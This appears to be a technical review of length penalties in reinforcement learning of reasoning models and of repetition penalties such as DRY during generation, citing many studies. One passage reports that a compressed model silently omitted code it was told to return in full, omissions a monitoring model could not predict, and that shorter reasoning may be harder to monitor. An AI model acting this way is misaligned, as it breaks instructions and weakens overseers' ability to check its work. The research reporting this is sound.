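The fixed penalty per step reduced accuracy on AIME to below that of the original model, but it did not reduce accuracy on MATH-500, even though the traces were 73% shorter. This fits the idea that hard problems need more steps. But the fixed penalty also produced far shorter traces than the other versions, so its strength may have contributed as much to the drop on AIME as its uniformity.

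The clearest test of importance weighting compares SWAP with the version that divides the same kind of penalty evenly. Average accuracy was identical, but SWAP's traces were 25% shorter. Training without any length penalty produced most of the accuracy gain and a 41% reduction in length, though the 12,000-token limit during training may have contributed to that reduction.

#### What the estimate can miss

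SWAP measures how well the model could answer if it had to stop after each step. As in Bogdan and colleagues' forced-answer test, a calculation can score highly while a step that determines which calculation comes next scores zero. Suppose that in the pencil trace "48 − 18 = 30" has a gain of 1, "So 30 pencils are left, and they have to go into 5 bags" a gain of 0, and "30 ÷ 5 = 6" a gain of 2. With τ = 1, the second step, which connects the two calculations, receives 67% of the length penalty.

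SWAP partly compensates for this by giving each token the sum of the rewards from its own step and all later ones. If the trace is 50% too long and λ is 1, the totals for the three steps are 2.50, 1.62 and 1.96. The connective step's total includes the reward for the division that follows it, but is still the lowest. SWAP also subtracts the average step reward before summing, which can make a total like this negative. In practice, a short connective sentence usually shares its 350-token step with some calculation, and the step is penalized as a whole. Shortening the steps to 150 tokens reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 83.6%. Giving the step rewards too much weight also reduced accuracy, most sharply on AIME.

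Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, also object that measures of progress can undervalue preparatory steps. They train a copy of the model to make one step unlikely, given the text before it. They then take the answer the original model would give just before that step and compare the two models' confidence in it. A large difference suggests that the original model was already relying on the computation behind the step. This method may catch some preparation that SWAP misses, but it still depends on a forced answer.

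They label the top 40% of steps as important and train a smaller model to recognise them. In correct answers, training then ignores negative advantages on important steps and reduces positive ones on the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.9% on six mathematics benchmarks with 2,491 tokens after this training, compared with 69.4% with 6,557 tokens before it. A similar length penalty without step weights reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens, and a method that scores steps by attention reached 73.1% with 2,922. As with SWAP, better targeting seems mainly to shorten the traces at about the same accuracy.

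*Correct, Concise and Complete*, a paper from Amazon, uses a simpler rule that penalises only the tokens after the first correct answer. Training with this rule shortened responses by 28% in Qwen3-8B and 40% in Qwen3-32B, and lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.5 points respectively. The training also included a fine-tuning stage, so the penalty may not be the only cause. But the drop in accuracy is similar to the gain that Kang and colleagues found from checking after the first answer.

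### Side effects outside mathematics

Shorter reasoning can carry over to tasks that weren't part of the training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) report that responses became 20% to 40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy. A model trained on mathematics also gave shorter responses on programming, instruction-following and general-knowledge tasks without losing accuracy. When they trained a software agent to write less, it used 67% fewer tokens and 52% fewer rounds.

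*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a length penalty on correct answers only. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but it got worse at counting the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word. Before training, it recited the words one by one and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the failures it had judged whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes.

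The recited words look redundant to a reader because they only copy the prompt, but the model needed them to check each word. It could still recite them, and did so again when the prompt asked it to think step by step. The problem didn't show up on the mathematics benchmark. The difference was measured on about 100 attempts per model, so its size is uncertain.

The most heavily compressed model also took shortcuts when asked to rewrite a program and return all of it. It made the important change but often left out later code that it only had to copy. When the code was reordered so that a later part needed editing, the model included that part and performance recovered. The omissions still broke the instruction to return the full program, and another model couldn't predict them from the reasoning.

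On one test, when a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, the model trained with a length penalty was more likely to write that it had relied on the hint. Shorter traces accounted for only part of the increase, and the authors could not explain the rest. Shorter reasoning could still be harder to monitor if the model leaves out relevant information. The authors found no severe side effects, but they tested only small models.

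### A penalty that made reasoning longer

In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a length penalty to encourage reasoning. They trained Qwen3 base models on open-ended tasks such as writing, where another model graded the answers and tended to give long ones higher scores. Without the penalty, the final answers grew quickly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

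The researchers therefore penalised answers that were much longer than the reasoning. The penalty began when an answer exceeded the reasoning by more than 512 tokens and rose steadily to its maximum at 2,048. A second penalty applied to any answer of more than 1,024 tokens. The reasoning then grew along with the answers, and the answers ended up shorter than they were without the penalties.

This penalty didn't apply to the reasoning itself, so it isn't evidence that penalizing reasoning tokens improves reasoning. A model could even reduce its penalty by padding its reasoning. The test of the penalty compared only lengths, although the full training method improved accuracy on several benchmarks.

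### Training data with missing steps

Developers often train new models on traces from existing ones, so steps that a length penalty removes from one model's reasoning can also be missing from another's training data. *Mind the Gap* (2025) removed intermediate steps from MetaMathQA, a set of worked mathematics solutions, and found that models trained on the altered solutions performed significantly worse. It also introduced a method for detecting and filling gaps in existing solutions, and models trained on the repaired solutions did better than those trained on the originals.

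Textbook solutions often have gaps like this because the author expects the reader to supply the missing step. Traces shortened by a length penalty could likewise omit steps that a weaker student model can't supply, much as weaker models benefited only partly from GPT-6 Astra's compact reasoning.

### Length penalties in released models

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Muse Spark, a model offered to the public, was trained to maximise correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. On some evaluations, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as its reasoning grew again. The penalty may have first removed redundant text that was easy to cut and left the model to add text where it helped, but Meta doesn't report which kinds of text disappeared or give the penalty's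 formula.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a more selective penalty that applies only to questions the model answers correctly often enough, and only to correct answers longer than a reference length. Exempting hard questions and wrong answers avoids both the difficulty mismatch and the reward for giving up early. Xiaomi says the penalty limits token growth and improves generalisation. Within a long correct answer, though, this kind of rule still can't distinguish needless repetition from the check that made the answer correct.

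## What do repetition penalties during generation remove?

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already in the text during generation, so the model is less likely to reuse them. It doesn't retrain the model, as a length penalty does. It also needs no list of words, unlike a ban on "wait", so it treats a number that the next step needs the same way as a pointless second check.

### Why reasoning models loop

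Repetition penalties address a fault in reasoning models, which sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happens in nine open models on AIME problems at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times.

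All nine models looped at low temperatures. At temperature 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

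They trained small transformers on a graph puzzle to see how such errors produce loops. A start node leads to a hub with five outward paths, one of which reaches the goal. Each training trace moves towards the goal but sometimes jumps back to the start, much as a reasoning trace returns to a fact it has already stated.

In the first version, the traces take the correct path from the hub 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. Training fails to teach the network which path is correct, so the network should split the 70% evenly among the five paths, about 14% each. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, which makes it the most likely move. At temperature 0, the network moved back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal 5% of the time, less often than it would by guessing. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

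In the second version, no move is hard to learn. The traces follow a randomly chosen path and return to the start only if it is wrong. The network should give each path a probability of 20%, but it gave one or two slightly more, and tended to favour the same ones each time it returned to the start. At temperature 0, it took the path it favoured most about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases.

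Raising the temperature nearly solved the second problem. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and the walks became as short as a perfect learner's. Raising it helped less with risk aversion, even after the researchers added some wrong turns to the training traces so that the network would learn to explore. At temperature 1, the network still needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal only 72% of the time. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because randomness gets the network out of the loop, but the network still hasn't learned which path to take. The OpenThinker3 students also kept writing longer answers than their teacher at temperatures where looping had largely disappeared.

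Changing the training data worked better in the second version of the puzzle. When the training traces slightly favoured untried paths, the network stopped looping at temperature 0 and always reached the goal.

### When a restatement turns into a loop

In the pencil trace, "So 30 pencils are left" leads to the division. A loop can also begin with a true statement that the model has already made, but the model then returns to earlier reasoning instead of taking a new step. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept re-deriving the fact that each two-letter word was in alphabetical order. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made progress. We therefore can't tell from the first restatement alone whether a loop has begun.

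*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning repeated ten-word or ten-token sequences from a long prompt. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 64% while the overlap was below 0.4, so moderate copying didn't go with lower accuracy. At higher overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, as the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. The copying may not have caused these failures, since a model that is already failing may copy more.

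Loops also become harder to leave as they repeat. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven models passages repeated up to 200 times and found that the probability the models assigned to the next repeated token rose steeply over the first few copies. Common sampling settings make this worse. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and discards the rest. Once the loop's next token reaches 90% by itself, it is the only candidate left, and if this happens at every position, the loop can't end.

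### Penalties on single tokens

The three standard penalties lower a candidate's score z if the token has already appeared. With c as the number of times it has appeared, they work as follows:

- The presence penalty changes z to z − α, however often the token has appeared.
- The frequency penalty changes z to z − αc.
- The repetition penalty changes z to z/θ if z is positive and to z × θ if z is negative, again regardless of the count.

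Consider a long derivation about a variable *x*. At some point the model is 99.9% sure that the next token is *x*, and the remaining 0.1% goes to a symbol it hasn't used yet. Lowering a score by s divides the token's odds by eˢ, which gives these probabilities for *x*:

| Earlier uses of *x* | Presence penalty, α = 1 | Frequency penalty, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 98.0% |
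| 20 | 99.7% | 71.2% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 11.0% |
| 40 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

After 40 uses, the model can hardly write *x* at all, although it is as sure as ever that *x* is correct.

Digits pose a slightly different problem. The alternatives to a digit are mostly other digits that have also appeared often, so only the difference in counts matters. If the right digit has appeared 300 times and the wrong one 200 times, a frequency penalty of 0.1 lowers the probability of the right digit from 99.9% to about 4%. The penalty then makes the model write the wrong number without shortening the trace.

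The repetition penalty is milder in this respect because it ignores how many times a token has appeared, but its strength depends on where the model's scores lie relative to zero, which is arbitrary. If *x* has a score of 20 and its unused rival 13.1, a penalty of θ = 1.3 lowers the probability of *x* from 99.9% to 91%. Adding 20 to both scores leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the same penalty then lowers *x* to 9%. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that the share of already used tokens with positive scores ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same value of θ can affect these models differently.

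Hollows also tested the penalty on JSON, a data format that uses the same brackets, commas and quotation marks repeatedly. The share of valid outputs fell from 97% to 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and to 23% at θ = 1.3. This is clear evidence that the penalty can block repetition that a text requires, but not that it does so in reasoning.

A weak penalty may also fail to end a loop. Chen and Wang show that under top-p sampling at 0.9, a position is sure to lock once the repeated token's probability reaches 90%, and a presence penalty of 1 only raises that threshold to 96.1%. In ten of their eleven models, 77% to 100% of the repeated passages stayed locked with this penalty. A frequency penalty counted over the whole text left none locked at the end, because it keeps growing until the model has to write something else. But the same growth also stops the model from writing *x* in the derivation.

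### Penalising recent matches

*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) tested these penalties on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation. The models answered AIME problems and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer.

The frequency penalty failed even at low values. In one trace, QwQ-32B repeated a token until the penalty on it became too high, then switched to repeating another. At the penalty's worst setting, 59.6% of QwQ-32B's GPQA answers degenerated into repetition. The repetition penalty worked better, but at low temperatures it still left up to about 4% of answers degenerate. At the higher value of 1.5, up to 45.5% of the distilled model's GPQA answers degenerated.

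Ginart and colleagues' own penalty removed nearly all the loops without lowering accuracy. QwQ-32B scored between 61% and 64% on GPQA at every temperature from 0 to 1.

#### How length and distance enter the formula

The method borrows from file compression. A Lempel-Ziv compressor saves space by replacing a repeated passage with an instruction to copy l tokens from d tokens back. The penalty adds α × Δ to each candidate's score, where Δ measures how many extra bits the compressor would need for that token:

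- Δ = log₂ V if the token isn't in the recent text, where V is the size of the vocabulary.
- Δ = log₂ δ if it appeared δ tokens back but doesn't continue a longer match.
- Δ = log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(ld)) − 1 if it extends a match of l tokens found d tokens back.

New tokens therefore get the largest bonus, which amounts to a penalty on the others. With the researchers' setting of α = 0.15, a window of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of about 128,000, the penalties relative to a new token are:

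| Next token | Δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the window | 17.0 | 0 |
| Appeared 400 tokens back, after different words | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Extends a 2-token match 400 tokens back | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Extends a 32-token match 400 tokens back | −1.0 | 2.7 |

A value restated in new words gets a penalty of 1.3 once, while a copied passage gets about 2.7 at nearly every token. Ginart and colleagues write that the penalty grows quickly with match length, but nearly all of that growth comes in the first two or three tokens of a match. If the model restates "each bag holds 6" in exactly the same words, the 6 is penalized almost as much as a token in a long copy. The short restatement gets a smaller total penalty mainly because it has fewer tokens.

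A long gap between repetitions also helps. If the model restated the 6 pencils after 3,000 tokens about discounts and delivery, the first 6 would be far outside the window. If no other 6 had appeared since, the repeated 6 would not be penalized, whereas a frequency penalty counts every earlier occurrence of a token, however far back.

This penalty also has a maximum of about 2.7. At temperature 0, it couldn't break a loop in which the model gives each repeated token more than about 15 times the probability of any new token. It probably works by discouraging repetition before the ratio gets that high.

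### A penalty that damages derivations

With DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", the penalty depends much more on the length of the match. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which several popular programs for running open models include. If a candidate token would extend a match of n tokens, and n is at least 2, DRY normally lowers its score by 0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻². The score drops by 1.4 for extending a 3-token match and by 70 for extending a 10-token match, which effectively bans the token. Line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks interrupt a match, so that DRY doesn't destroy formatting.

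On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% with no penalty, 92.0% with DRY, 88.4% with a repetition penalty and 81.2% with a ban on repeated short sequences. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general chat. Chen and Wang found much larger accuracy losses in smaller models. They also tested a penalty that counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens and acts only from the third copy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no penalty.

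| Model and test | DRY | Count of long repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | −11.4 | −1.0 |

Chen and Wang attribute the losses to derivations constantly reusing expressions. On one MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-4B lost under DRY, 58 hit the token limit, so DRY also made some traces longer.

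The models also had trouble with deliberate copying. In tasks that required repeating a fixed note in every record of a table, neither model got any record right with DRY. They inserted extra spaces into later copies, which prevented an exact match.

On the mathematics tests, the count penalty avoided nearly all of the loss, and no answer looped until it reached the length limit. Restating a value in a few words is unlikely to trigger the penalty, because the preceding 24 tokens would also have to match. But the penalty can't detect a loop in which the model keeps making the same point in different words. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models produce such loops and that methods aimed at repeated wording miss them.

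Nobody seems to have measured the loss of restated values directly. The miscopied factor is a single example, and some of the drop in accuracy comes from traces that ran out of tokens. A better test would mark every restated value in traces generated without a penalty, count how many disappear when the penalty is on, and then exempt only those values from the penalty to see whether accuracy recovers.

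### What developers recommend

Developers of open reasoning models mostly advise users to set the temperature high enough to avoid looping, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the model pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Ginart and colleagues put the usual minimum for these models at 0.5 to 0.7. Chen and Wang used the developers' settings for Qwen3, which were a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and a choice among the 20 most likely tokens, with no repetition penalty. This advice may not apply to newer or closed models.

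Hollows found that Ollama, a program for running open models, applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. Someone who follows only the model developer's advice on temperature may therefore be using a penalty without knowing it.
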